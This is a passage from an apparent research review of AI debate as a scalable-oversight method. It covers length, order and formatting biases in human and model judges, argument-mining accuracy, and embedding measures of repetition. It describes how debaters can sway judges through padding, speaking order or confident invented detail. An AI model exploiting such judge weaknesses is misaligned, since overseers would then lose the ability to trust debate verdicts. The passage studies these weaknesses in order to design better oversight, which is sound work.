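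In debates with no rewriting, 70.8% of people chose the side that spoke first. That share was 66.9% when the first speaker had the rewritten turns and 49.7% when the second speaker had them. Rewriting seems to have helped the second speaker a good deal and the first speaker not at all, but the regression behind the 8.6-point estimate assumes that it helps both equally. Only 72 people judged the debates without rewriting, so the asymmetry could be chance. Even so, I would not rely on 8.6 points as the advantage that any one speaker can expect.

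Speaking order had a larger apparent effect than any of the rewriting. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the debates with no rewriting, the figures were 75% and 32%. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The culprit's accuser went first in two of them (where accuracy was 72% and 66%) and second in the other two (51% and 29%), so differences between the stories could also explain the gap.

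Difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the stories, because readers on the website that published them had found the culprit about as easily in the 51% story as in the 72% one. Swapping the order within each story would show whether speaking first is an advantage. If it is, System A would benefit in the reservoir debate, where it speaks first and is wrong.

*MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares human and model judges directly, though on spoken conversation instead of debate. The judges heard two systems' replies to the same speaker and chose the better one. Over 1,602 comparisons, people preferred the longer reply 56.5% of the time and the shorter one 43.5%, a gap of 12.9 points before rounding. Among the model judges, the gap was 14.2 points for GPT-4o Realtime, 17.3 for Qwen-Omni-Turbo and 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

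The figures from Du, Huang and colleagues don't really support their conclusion that model judges have a stronger length bias than people. Gemini's gap is about a third of the human gap, and the other two models' intervals overlap with the human interval. The experimenters also didn't hold quality equal. The replies came from systems of very different ability, and very short replies tended to be poor, so some of the preference for length was probably justified.

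In one preparatory experiment, Khan and colleagues gave human judges debates with either short arguments (80 to 110 words) or long ones (300 to 350 words), keeping the two sides equal in length. Accuracy in debates that people read without taking part stayed between 86% and 92% across all the experiments, including this one. Of the 16 judges who filled in a questionnaire, 56% said longer arguments were easier to judge. Since neither side was longer, the experiment couldn't test for length bias, but the results suggest that people may like longer arguments without getting many more answers right.

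### How models respond

Khan and colleagues also provided the early evidence from AI debates. They noticed that debaters who revised their arguments in response to criticism won more often but also wrote much more, so it was unclear whether the arguments had improved. They then ran a tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo each wrote arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The debaters' Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, rose with the word count.

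Khan and colleagues attribute the rise to length bias, which probably explains some of it. However, a debater with 300 words can also quote more of a story that the judge has not read. The tournament included no padded arguments to separate the two effects, and its models date from 2023.

Soumik tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on the padded and truncated pairs. The table gives each model's scores under two procedures. In the first, the judge is simply asked for a verdict. In the other, it reasons step by step, fills in a rubric and sees each pair in both orders.

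| Judge | Preference for padded length, plain prompt | Preference for padded length, elaborate procedure | Accuracy on truncated pairs, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the plain prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter one. All five, including those that favoured padding, nearly always identified the complete answer in the truncated pairs.

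The evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers is weak, though. Its score of −0.12 over 50 pairs means that it preferred the shorter answer in six more pairs than the longer one. A judge with no length preference that never declared a tie would show a gap at least that large nearly half the time. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro had gaps of 22 and 20 pairs, which are much harder to attribute to chance.

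The pairs are also flawed, because in 16 of the 50 the model asked to expand the answer made it shorter. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so in about a third of the set the longer answer is the original rather than a padded copy.

The effect of the prompt is perhaps more useful to a debate designer than the ranking of models, which newer systems have made outdated. Under the elaborate procedure, all five judges favoured the longer answer. For Claude, the same procedure raised agreement with human preferences on a standard benchmark from 58.0% to 69.5%. A designer who looked only at agreement would see a clear improvement and miss that the procedure also changed how Claude responded to padding. If the people who supplied those preferences also liked longer answers, part of the extra agreement might come from that change.

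A judge's preference for length on one task is also a poor guide to its preference on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the strongest preferences for length on Soumik's written answers, with a gap of 40 points between longer and shorter answers. It had the weakest on the spoken replies in *MTalk-Bench*, with a gap of 4.1. The tests differ in too many ways to say why. A designer will have to test a judge on debates to learn how it responds to length in them.

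### Equal word budgets

The simplest correction is to give both sides the same number of words. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic without a word limit, and it learned to win through length. In the reservoir debate, a cap of 60 words per turn would have left A1, B1, A3 and B3 untouched and removed most of A2 and B2.

Word limits are hard to enforce. Khan and colleagues found that Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than requested. They settled on asking for 100 words and rejecting any argument under 70 or over 150. Under that rule, one side's argument could still be twice as long as the other's.

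A length limit may also favour the side with the simpler case. Saying that the algae fell after the treatment takes fewer words than explaining why another reservoir is a fair comparison. A tight limit could force System B to drop either the comparison or the weekly counts that support it, and the judge would see a weaker case than System B has.

Even when two answers are equally long, judges can still be swayed by other qualities that usually come with length. Zou and colleagues also measured a preference for informative answers, which add explanations, facts or examples to a minimal reply. They measured it the same way, as the gap between accuracy when the more informative answer was correct and accuracy when it was wrong. In one of their cases, the question asks for the name of a park. One answer correctly states that the image doesn't show the name, while the other invents one and claims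 it is written on a bench. The judge picked the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the name couldn't be determined.

When Zou and colleagues restricted the benchmark to answers of similar length, GPT-4o's gap for informativeness fell from 59.0 points to 44.6. Across the four models they tested on two benchmarks, the remaining gaps ranged from 26.0 to 45.5 points. Length therefore explains part of the preference for detailed wrong answers, but most of it remains when the lengths match, and a debater with only 60 words can still make specific, false claims.

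Overall accuracy can hide this problem. GPT-4o scored 66.5% on the main benchmark, where the more informative answer was correct in about 68% of cases. It was right in 85.3% of those cases and 26.3% of the rest. If the two kinds of case were equally common, its accuracy would be about 56%.

Formatting can also give a debater an advantage, and a word limit doesn't remove it. Soumik showed judges the same content in plain prose and with headings and bullet points, and four of the five models strongly preferred the formatted version. On 30 of these pairs, two human readers chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while those four models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Requiring both debaters to write in plain prose would be an easy way to remove this difference.

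### Padded controls and changes to the judge

Padded controls measure a judge's bias without restricting the debaters. For A2, an experimenter could show each of three groups of judges a different version of the turn: the original, a 30-word version that makes the same points, or one in which System A declines to add anything. Suppose the groups end at 0.50, 0.44 and 0.40, respectively. Repeating the argument would account for four points of the ten-point shift, and the extra length for the other six.

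This works only if the padding is empty, which is easier to check in A2 than in most texts. An added example can make an argument clearer without adding a fact, and a judge who prefers the clearer version isn't necessarily biased. The result also applies only to the judge and the kind of padding tested. Soumik had one model write all the expansions and warns that its filler may not resemble the way people pad their writing.

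Warning judges about a bias may not make them more accurate. Liu and colleagues report that, among people who read a rewritten debate, those who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they were no more accurate, at 52% against 51%. The rewritten side was telling the truth in half the debates, so distrusting it led people to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Judges who learn to distrust long arguments could likewise become less swayed by length without becoming more accurate.

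Changing how a model judges has had mixed results too. Soumik found no procedure that reduced the preference for length in every model. Zou and colleagues had more success with a method that makes the judge correct both answers against the image, combine the corrected versions, and then compare the originals with the result. GPT-4o's length gap fell from 32.9 to 20.3 points and its accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%, though the method adds a step to every judgment.

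A simpler version, in which GPT-4o compared both answers with its own, cut the length gap further, to 16.9 points. But the judge started rejecting correct details that its own answer had left out, which lowered its accuracy slightly to 65.1%, the lowest of the three judges. Both methods also require a judge who can check the claims, and in many oversight debates the judge cannot see the evidence.

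### Adjusting for length afterwards

It is also possible to leave the texts and the judge alone and adjust the results. The best-known example is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a model judge compares answers in pairs. Researchers fit a regression to the judge's verdicts and then predict how often a system would win if both texts were the same length. In a simplified form, the regression is

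log(p / (1 − p)) = θ + φd,

where p is the probability that the judge picks System A and d is the difference in length between the two sides. φ captures how strongly length goes with winning, and θ captures everything else that makes System A more or less likely to win. Setting d to zero gives the length-controlled win rate:

p<sub>0</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>).

Suppose Systems A and B hold 100 debates. System A writes more in 80 of them and wins 56 of those (70%). It writes less in the other 20 and wins 8 (40%). Its raw win rate is therefore 64%. For simplicity, let d be 1 when System A writes more and −1 when it writes less. The two win rates correspond to log-odds of 0.85 and −0.41, so θ is their midpoint, 0.22, and φ is half their difference, 0.63. Setting d to 0 gives a length-controlled win rate of about 55.5%, which reduces System A's margin above 50% from 14 points to about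 5.5.

The adjustment is fair if System A won its longer debates by padding them, because it then removes an unearned advantage. But if System A wrote more because it had found a second reason, as the longer debaters did in the detective stories, the adjustment takes away credit for a better case. The regression makes the same adjustment in both cases because it includes the number of words but no measure of their content.

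The adjustment also describes an average over many debates, so it can't show whether length swayed the judge of one transcript. A similar regression on individual turns could estimate how far 100 extra words usually shift a judge. But long turns usually contain more arguments than short ones, so that estimate, like the adjustment, couldn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the extra arguments.

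Given enough turns, a regression that included both word count and the number of new arguments could estimate how far each moves a judge. For example, A2 moved the judge ten points with 220 words and no new arguments, while A3 moved the judge twenty points with 50 words and one new argument. Someone would have to identify the arguments in every turn before running the regression.

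## How reliably can software extract the arguments from a transcript?

A person could mark the arguments in the reservoir debate in a few minutes, but a study of several hundred debates needs software. Argument mining is the automatic extraction of argument units, and the relations between them, from text. Any automatic measure that counts arguments or maps how they relate depends on it.

### From text to argument graph

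Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) describe the usual four steps in *ArgBench*. The software first separates the argumentative parts of the text from the rest, then labels each argumentative part as, for instance, a claim or a premise (a reason given for a claim). Next it decides which parts are related, and finally whether each relation is support or attack. In B1, the 38% fall in the untreated reservoir is a premise. It supports the claim that the treatment did not cause the fall, and that claim attacks the opening claim of A1. Drawing the arguments as points and the relations as arrows gives an argument graph.

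Researchers don't agree on names for these steps. Ajjour and colleagues use "relation identification" to mean deciding whether one unit supports or attacks another, while *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean deciding whether two units are related at all. *Designing and Analysing Argument Mining Pipelines* (Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla, 2026), a review of 164 studies, found the same inconsistency across the field. Scores for tasks with the same name may therefore measure different things.

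The scores themselves are simpler. Suppose a human annotator marks ten units in the reservoir debate and a program returns twelve, eight of which match the annotator's. Precision is the share of the program's units that are right, 8/12 or 67%. Recall is the share of the annotator's units that the program found, 8/10 or 80%. F1 combines them as

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is 0.73 here and is low whenever either of the two is low. In macro-F1, the same average that Elasky and colleagues used for judges' verdicts, a rare label such as "attack" counts as much as a common one.

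The result also depends on what counts as a match. In B3, the annotator might mark "the algae there began to decline in mid-May", while the program also includes the words "Weekly counts show that". Exact matching would count this as two errors, a missed unit and a false one, while a rule requiring 50% overlap would count it as correct.

### What a debate adds to an essay

Researchers often test argument mining on student essays, where attacks are rare. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, tested relation labelling on 80 essays, and only 42 of the 2,407 candidate pairs were attacks. They considered only pairs within the same paragraph, because essay writers seldom link arguments across paragraphs. In an oversight debate, however, most useful turns attack something the other side said earlier.

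The earlier statement may be a long way back. A3 objects to the comparison in B1, and those two turns are 370 words apart. Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, found that models mostly linked neighbouring units and missed distant ones. In two of their three collections (Reddit threads and conversations from a mystery game), about a quarter of relations spanned at least three sentences. Some replies also mean little by themselves. In one Reddit thread, "You are wrong" was an attack on "he's killing it", and a program could only work that out from the surrounding conversation.

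Debaters attack inferences as well as claims. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who argues that it rained because the lawn is wet. One reply is that the lawn is dry. Another is that the sprinkler ran overnight, which accepts that the lawn is wet but disputes the inference that it rained. The second reply is called an undercut. B1's comparison is also an undercut, since it accepts the treatment and the 40% fall and disputes only that the treatment explains the fall. Pirozelli and colleagues represent an undercut by adding a point in the middle of the inference that the attack can target.

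Human annotators also distinguish between an attack on a claim and an attack on the step from that claim to a conclusion. *AMELIA* (Savingy and Yun, 2025) reproduces an annotated text that argues for separating rubbish. The writer admits that sorting is annoying, then adds that Germany produces far too much rubbish. The annotators recorded the second remark as an attack on the step from "it is annoying" to "we shouldn't do it". Recording it as an attack on "it is annoying" would have misrepresented the writer, who agrees that sorting is annoying.

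Debaters also leave premises out. B1 omits the premise that the two reservoirs were alike apart from the treatment, and A3 attacks that premise. If the software only copies stretches of text, the graph won't contain the premise A3 attacks. Pirozelli and colleagues have a model supply the missing premises. Two raters gave the results an average of 2.86 out of 3 on short textbook arguments, although the model can also add trivial premises. Anyone measuring progress would need to mark the added premises, or System B would get credit for an argument it never made.

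Annotators of dialogue need a scheme that records how turns respond to each other. The best-known is Inference Anchoring Theory, which Budzynska and Reed introduced in 2011. It connects what speakers do, such as arguing, questioning or agreeing, with relations of inference, conflict and rephrasing between the propositions they put forward. Annotators used this scheme for QT30, a large collection of exchanges from the BBC programme *Question Time*.

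Bhargava and colleagues simplified their graphs by converting inference to support and conflict to attack, and left rephrasing for later work. That omission would be a serious problem for scoring progress. A2 rephrases A1 and B2 rephrases B1, so a program without a rephrasing relation must either leave the repeated material unconnected or record it as new support.

Other designs cannot link one turn to another. La Cava, Monea and Greco (2026), in *Who Argues What?*, trained models to tag claims and premises in 44 televised US election debates, which contain 17,289 claims and 14,230 premises. The models process one turn at a time, so they can tag a debate as it happens. A model working this way could find the claims and premises in B2 but couldn't detect that System B had made the same argument before.

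### Current performance

The table below gives results for different parts of the task. It includes one more source, *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026), which compared models up to GPT-5.2.

| Source and material | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ajjour and colleagues, web discussions | Find units, exact match | F1 0.21 for GPT-4.1, 0.27 for the best model trained on the task |
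| Pirozelli and colleagues, textbook arguments | Find units, ignoring minor wording | F1 0.76 |
| Pirozelli and colleagues, student essays | Find units, exact match | F1 0.33 |
| Bhargava and colleagues, *Question Time* | Find units, 50% overlap | Precision 0.51, recall 0.64 |
| Bhargava and colleagues, *Question Time* | Find and label relations | Precision 0.44, recall 0.22 |
| Baba and Chudziak, student essays | Label relations between known units | Macro-F1 0.585, F1 for attacks 0.43 |
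| Pietroń and colleagues, online comments | Label sentences as for, against or neither | Accuracy 78.0% |

Models score highest on the easiest task, which is identifying the side a sentence takes on a topic after someone has already separated the sentences. Pietroń and colleagues tested models on this task, and GPT-5.2 reached 91.9% on a collection where every text was an argument and the only choices were for and against. In an oversight debate, a reader can usually infer the answer from the speaker's assigned side. The models' most common error on a separate collection of online comments is more worrying. They tended to treat neutral sentences as arguments, which would inflate the argument count in a wordy transcript.

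ArgBench covers more of the process. GPT-4.1, with a few worked examples in the prompt, had the best average macro-F1 across its 16 mining tasks, at 0.597. That average combines labelling tasks with the much harder task of finding exact boundaries.

Researchers disagree about which step causes the most trouble. Pirozelli and colleagues blame the step that identifies units. When they gave their system the correct units, its F1 for detecting links rose from 0.21 to 0.52 on medical abstracts and from 0.004 to 0.23 on student essays. But they required exact matches, so a few extra words in a unit could also make every link to it count as wrong. And 0.23 is low for a system given all the correct units. A 2022 system by Morio and colleagues, trained for the task, reached 0.56 on the essays while finding the units itself.

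Bhargava and colleagues, who accepted 50% overlap, instead found that the main difficulty was deciding which units belonged together. Their best set-up for *Question Time* found nearly two thirds of the units but recovered only 22% of the relations. When it paired the right units, it nearly always recognised support and was good at recognising attack. Their unit scores also dropped sharply under exact matching. But a few stray words rarely change which argument a unit expresses, so 50% overlap seems the more sensible rule for scoring debates, and by that rule missing relations are the larger problem.

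Newer models have since overtaken the ones that produced these results, and Bhargava and colleagues used open models with only 12 to 14 billion parameters, so better models will probably raise the scores. There is also some evidence that general ability transfers better than specialised training. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) used 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament, labelled by three experts in EU politics. Large reasoning models with no special training did better on this new material than smaller models trained to label relations.

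Baba and Chudziak used debate to improve the labelling. Two copies of a model argued for different labels, and a stronger model chose between them. Debating every pair gave a macro-F1 of 0.561, lower than the 0.578 from asking the stronger model directly. Debating only the 14% of pairs where the first model was uncertain gave the 0.585 in the table. With so few attacks in the test set, that small advantage could easily disappear on other essays.

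### Scoring relations with a model's probabilities

Most of these programs have a language model write down the relation between two arguments. Alfano and colleagues instead use the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word before it writes one. They give the model two arguments, their speakers and the debate up to the later argument, then take the probabilities of "Attack", "Support" and "Unrelated" and rescale them to add up to one.

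The program records an attack if

p<sub>attack</sub> − (p<sub>support</sub> + p<sub>unrelated</sub>) > θ,

where θ is a threshold that the user chooses. The same rule applies to support. The difference on the left becomes the strength of the relation. Because the probabilities add up to one, it equals 2p<sub>attack</sub> − 1, so a threshold of zero requires a probability above 50%.

Suppose the model reads A3 and B1 and assigns probabilities of 0.80 to attack, 0.05 to support and 0.15 to unrelated. The program records an attack of strength 0.60. If the probabilities were 0.45, 0.15 and 0.40, it would record no relation, even though attack would still be the most likely label.

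Alfano and colleagues used a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to try this on ten short debates they had created. They had no human labels for the relations, so they counted how often the program had speakers attacking their own arguments or supporting the other side's, both of which should be rare. Speakers attacked their own arguments in 7.2% of the attacks it extracted, compared with 17.8% when the model was simply prompted for an answer. They supported the other side's arguments in 1.1% of the supports, compared with 14.9%.

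The improvement is encouraging, but a bad extractor could pass this check. Because the model has access to the speakers' identities, it could label every pair from opposing speakers as an attack and every pair from the same speaker as support. It would then make no errors of either kind, regardless of the arguments' content. The check also counts a correct result as an error when a debater contradicts their own earlier statement.

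The number of relations the program found is another reason for caution. It found a relation in about 80% of all possible pairs, or 36 relations in a debate with ten arguments. In the *Question Time* test set, human annotators marked about two relations for every three units. The two kinds of debate differ, but it seems unlikely that one argument supports or attacks the other in 80% of the pairs in a short exchange.

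Alfano and colleagues also use probabilities to set a starting strength for each argument. They ask the model to rate each argument, then raise the rating if the argument's words were easy to predict from the preceding text. Repetition is easy to predict, so this adjustment could favour A2 over B3, which adds new evidence.

### How errors compound

Even a fairly accurate extractor can lose most of a long exchange. Suppose it finds 80% of the units and, when it has both ends of a link, gets the link right 70% of the time. Assume that the errors are independent, and treat each turn as one unit. The attack of B1 on A1 then survives extraction with probability

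0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.448,

or about 45%.

The outcome of the reservoir debate depends on a longer chain, in which B3 attacks A3, A3 attacks B1, and B1 attacks A1. That takes four units and three links, so the whole chain survives with probability

0.8<sup>4</sup> × 0.7<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.14.

Each further reply multiplies the probability by 0.56. The extractor therefore does worst on debates in which the two sides keep answering each other, and these are among the debates that a measure of progress should reward. A broken chain can also make the wrong side appear to win. If the extractor misses B3, A3 looks like an unanswered objection in the graph, which counts in System A's favour.

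Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, because some transcripts are harder than others. Suppose the software finds 95% of units and gets 90% of links right in the easier half of debates, but only 65% of units and 50% of links in the harder half. The averages are still 80% and 70%, but the software would recover the full four-turn chain about 31% of the time, averaging 59% in the easy debates and 2% in the hard ones.

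The 80% and 70% are also too high for real dialogue. Bhargava and colleagues report a recall of 22% for relations, which already includes failures to find the units. If software had that chance of finding each link in the chain, it would find all three only about 1% of the time.

### When human annotators disagree

All these scores treat human annotation as the correct answer, but annotators often disagree. Researchers commonly settle the matter by majority vote, as Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla note, which hides how close the vote was. To report the disagreement, they often use Cohen's kappa,

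κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>),

where p<sub>o</sub> is how often two annotators agree and p<sub>e</sub> is how often they would agree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

For the online comments in the table, Pietroń and colleagues report a kappa of 0.723 between human annotators. The frequencies of the three labels imply chance agreement of about 41%, so the annotators agreed on roughly 84% of sentences. GPT-5.2's accuracy of 78.0% is only about 6 percentage points below that, and some of its "errors" may be on sentences where people would also have disagreed.

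Dividing a text into units leaves even more room for disagreement. Pirozelli and colleagues found that their system often merged two sentences that the textbook's author had kept apart, and that both versions were often reasonable. In B3, one annotator might mark a single argument that the decline began too early, while another might separate the weekly counts, the claim that something else was reducing the algae, and the conclusion that the comparison is fair. The first annotator would credit System B with one new unit and the second with three, for the same 60 words.

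Written rules can reduce this problem, for example a rule that a reason and the conclusion drawn from it are always separate units. The program can also give different results on the same text. Pirozelli and colleagues noticed considerable variation when they ran their system repeatedly. Combining several runs may help. Pietroń and colleagues gained an average of about 4.5 percentage points on the online comments by asking each question in four ways and taking a vote.

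### Averages over many debates

A noisy extractor can still be useful for comparing large groups of debates. Suppose debates in one format contain n arguments on average, and the program finds a share r of them and adds f false ones. It will report

rn + f

arguments per debate. If r and f are the same for two formats, f cancels out of the comparison and the difference shrinks by the factor r. With r at 0.64, a true difference of two arguments appears as 1.28. Random errors make each debate's count unreliable, but with enough debates the average settles down and the better format still comes out ahead.

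Extraction errors can distort a comparison between debate formats when the formats differ in ways that affect the errors. Suppose one format produces eight arguments in 600 words and another produces seven in 1,000 words. The program finds 64% of the real arguments in both, but also mistakes neutral text for an argument once every 200 words. It reports about 8.1 arguments for the shorter format and 9.5 for the longer one, which reverses the true order. This is length bias, introduced by the extractor instead of the judge, and running more debates would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

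Missed relations can also skew a comparison between debate formats. Current programs tend to miss relations between distant turns, so a format that encourages debaters to return to earlier points may appear to produce less engagement than one where debaters answer only the previous turn.

Researchers can check for this by annotating a sample of debates from each format by hand and comparing the program's precision and recall across formats. If the error rates are similar, the comparison between averages is probably sound. If they differ, the researchers can estimate r and f separately for each format and correct the counts. Neither approach corrects the graph of a single debate. For the reservoir debate, someone should read the six turns and restore the missing links in the program's draft before scoring it.

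## Do later turns add new arguments?

Once someone has listed the claims in each turn, the next step is to check which ones appeared earlier. Debaters can reword old claims, so software has to compare claims by meaning, which most researchers do using sentence embeddings.

### Prior-argument similarity

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred of them, that a model computes from a piece of text. Developers train the model to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Each list describes an arrow, and cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way:

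cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and |a| is the length of the arrow. Arrows that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and arrows at right angles have a similarity of 0. For example, the two-number lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

Lai uses this to define prior-argument similarity. For each claim c in a turn, the software finds the closest claim from any earlier turn, by either side:

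r(c) = max cos(z(c), z(c′)),

where z(c) is the embedding of c, and c′ runs over all the earlier claims. The turn's score is the average of r(c) over its claims. The first turn has no score because nothing comes before it. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) included a forerunner in *ROSCOE*, a set of measures for step-by-step reasoning, but theirs uses only the closest pair in the whole text, so one repeated sentence determines the score.

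The table applies the formula to the reservoir debate, with two claims per turn and invented similarities.

| Turn | Claim | Closest earlier claim | Similarity | Turn score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Algae in an untreated reservoir fell by 38% | Algae fell by 40% after treatment (A1) | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| B1 | The algae would have declined without treatment | The treatment caused the fall (A1) | 0.70 | |
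| A2 | Algae fell by 40% after treatment | The same claim in A1 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| A2 | The treatment caused the fall | The same claim in A1 | 0.96 | |
| B2 | Algae in the untreated reservoir fell by 38% | The same claim in B1 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| B2 | The algae would have declined anyway | The same claim in B1 | 0.93 | |
| A3 | The second reservoir is not a fair comparison | Algae in the untreated reservoir fell by 38% (B2) | 0.66 | 0.73 |
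| A3 | Treated water caused the 38% fall there | Algae in an untreated reservoir fell by 38% (B1) | 0.80 | |
| B3 | The second reservoir is still a fair comparison | The second reservoir is not a fair comparison (A3) | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| B3 | Algae there began to decline before the treatment | Algae in an untreated reservoir fell by 38% (B1) | 0.77 | |

The two repetitive turns, A2 and B2, correctly have the highest scores, but B3's score is too high. B3 contains the best evidence in the debate, yet its score is closer to B2's than to A3's because one of its claims differs by one word from a claim in A3. If the extractor had kept only the claim about the earlier decline, B3 would have scored 0.77.

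B3 also follows ten earlier claims, while B1 follows only two. Extra claims can raise the highest similarity but never lower it, so scores tend to rise during a debate even if the speakers aren't becoming more repetitive. Lai checks for this by also comparing each claim with a fixed number of earlier ones.

### Debates in six languages

Lai scored 426 debates, which covered 71 motions from the World Universities Debating Championship in English, Arabic, Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 took the four speaking roles, two on each side, and each spoke twice. The instructions allowed four or five sentences a turn, which limited padding.

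Average similarity was 0.66 in English and 0.71 in Chinese. Chinese scored above English with all three embedding models Lai tried. The other four languages scored above English with two of the models and below it with one.

Much of the Chinese result also seems to come from the language or its embeddings. When Lai translated the Chinese debates on a subset of 30 motions into English and scored them again, the gap shrank from 0.047 to 0.009. The gap was 0.014 when the English debates were also translated, into Chinese and back. A designer therefore can't use the same cut-off for every language and embedding model, such as calling everything above 0.8 repetitive.

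Scores for individual motions are unstable too. Lai generated debates on ten of the motions three times. The motion with the largest Chinese–English gap in the first run, 0.102, had gaps of 0.020 and 0.024 in the next two.

### What human readers made of the scores

Annotators read 200 pairs of claims, each with an earlier claim and a later one, to see whether high similarity meant repetition. They sorted these into four categories, from "new" to "substantive repetition", and agreed on 83% of the pairs. Lai then compared their labels with the automatic scores using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

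The embeddings scored only 0.195. A slower model that processes both claims together scored 0.255, and a language model that judged each pair using the annotators' written categories scored 0.553. The test was hard because the final human labels put no pair in the "new" category, so the methods had to make fine distinctions between related claims. Embeddings would probably do better at separating related claims from unrelated ones.

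The language model ranked the pairs fairly well but underestimated the amount of repetition relative to human readers. It labeled 167 of the 200 pairs as new and only 1.5% of the 200 as substantive repetition, compared with 19.5% for the human readers. Anyone using such a model to count repeated arguments would need to calibrate it against human labels first.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) had more success with a model judge on essays in *Argument Collapse*. Their judge chose one of four levels of overlap for each pair of main arguments. When they merged the four levels into two, "substantial overlap" and "little or none", the judge agreed with each of two annotators on 93% of 100 pairs. But separate essays on the same question don't respond to each other, so the judge didn't have to distinguish a repeated claim from a rebuttal of it.

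Rebuttals are common among the highest scores. Lai took 200 pairs from the most similar tenth of the English and Chinese claims and had a model label what the later claim was doing. It labelled 35% as rebuttals, 36.5% as refinements or extensions, and only 28.5% as redundant restatements. (Lai spot-checked just 20 of these labels by hand.)

The labels also complicate the comparison between languages. Chinese claims were about twice as likely as English ones to fall in the top tenth for similarity (13.7% against 6.3%), but restatements made up 17% of the Chinese pairs in that group and 40% of the English ones. Multiplying these percentages suggests that highly similar restatements accounted for about 2.3% of Chinese claims and 2.5% of English claims, so the extra Chinese pairs may have been mostly replies and refinements. Lai, however, estimates from the human labels that Chinese debates had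 about five percentage points more substantive repetition, assuming that a given similarity score means the same thing in both languages.

### Why a rebuttal looks like a repeat

A debater who contradicts a claim usually keeps most of its words. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) studied software that uses embeddings to check whether a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. The software accepted all 56 of the rewrites that altered an instruction's meaning. One of these changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, and the similarity between the two was 0.96.

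In Frias's test sentences, those that reversed the original's meaning shared about 72% of their words with it, while faithful rewrites in new words shared about 6%. A measure that responds to wording will therefore tend to rate a contradiction as more similar to the original than a faithful paraphrase is. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which negating one of two nearly identical sentences raised their similarity score from 0.96 to 0.98.

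Embeddings do contain some information about reversals. Frias also compared reversals with paraphrases that kept as many of the original words, and the two best embedding models ranked the paraphrase higher 79% to 90% of the time. Each comparison used only ten pairs of each kind. Better embeddings might improve the score for B3, but in a real debate the number of shared words varies from claim to claim, and that variation can outweigh the difference in meaning.

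### Asking for new material

Lai ran a second set of 426 debates with one extra instruction. In every turn, the speaker had to introduce at least one argument, example, causal mechanism, effect on some group, or tradeoff that had not come up before. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had not taken part in the debates, then scored the English and Chinese debates from both sets on scales from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change in scores with the instruction.

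| Measure | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-argument similarity | −0.023 | −0.020 |
| Development of the arguments | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Engagement with the other side | +0.70 | +0.10 (could be chance) |
| Quality of the final arguments | +0.76 | +0.27 (could be chance) |

Similarity fell by nearly the same amount in both languages, but final quality rose significantly only in English. The same drop in similarity can therefore come with quite different improvements in debate quality.

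Some of the gains may also come from length. Transcripts grew by 24% in English and 30% in Chinese under the instruction, and a model judge may favour longer ones. But length doesn't easily explain why English gained more, because the Chinese debates grew more.

Across all 284 debates that Gemini scored, higher similarity went with lower quality. Among debates on the same motion, a 0.01 increase in similarity corresponded to a drop of 0.16 points for development and 0.10 for final quality. But this calculation mixes debates with and without the extra instruction, so part of the relationship may come from other effects of the instruction. In debates without the instruction, the correlations were all negative but weak, and the strongest was −0.29, for development in English.

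Lai also had the judge score shortened versions of 20 debates. Final quality was about 8.2 out of 10 after four turns, and the last four turns brought no measurable gain. They may still have helped a little, since scores near the top of the scale left little room to show an improvement.

### New evidence or a shifted threshold

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) studied a debate in which three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Ji instructed one copy to be sceptical, one to defend the claim, and one to check it as an expert in the field. The copies gave separate verdicts in the first round, then read one another's arguments and gave verdicts again. A fixed rule, usually a majority vote, produced the final answer. Ji used 1,950 examples from six datasets and ran the debate on each example in all six speaking orders.

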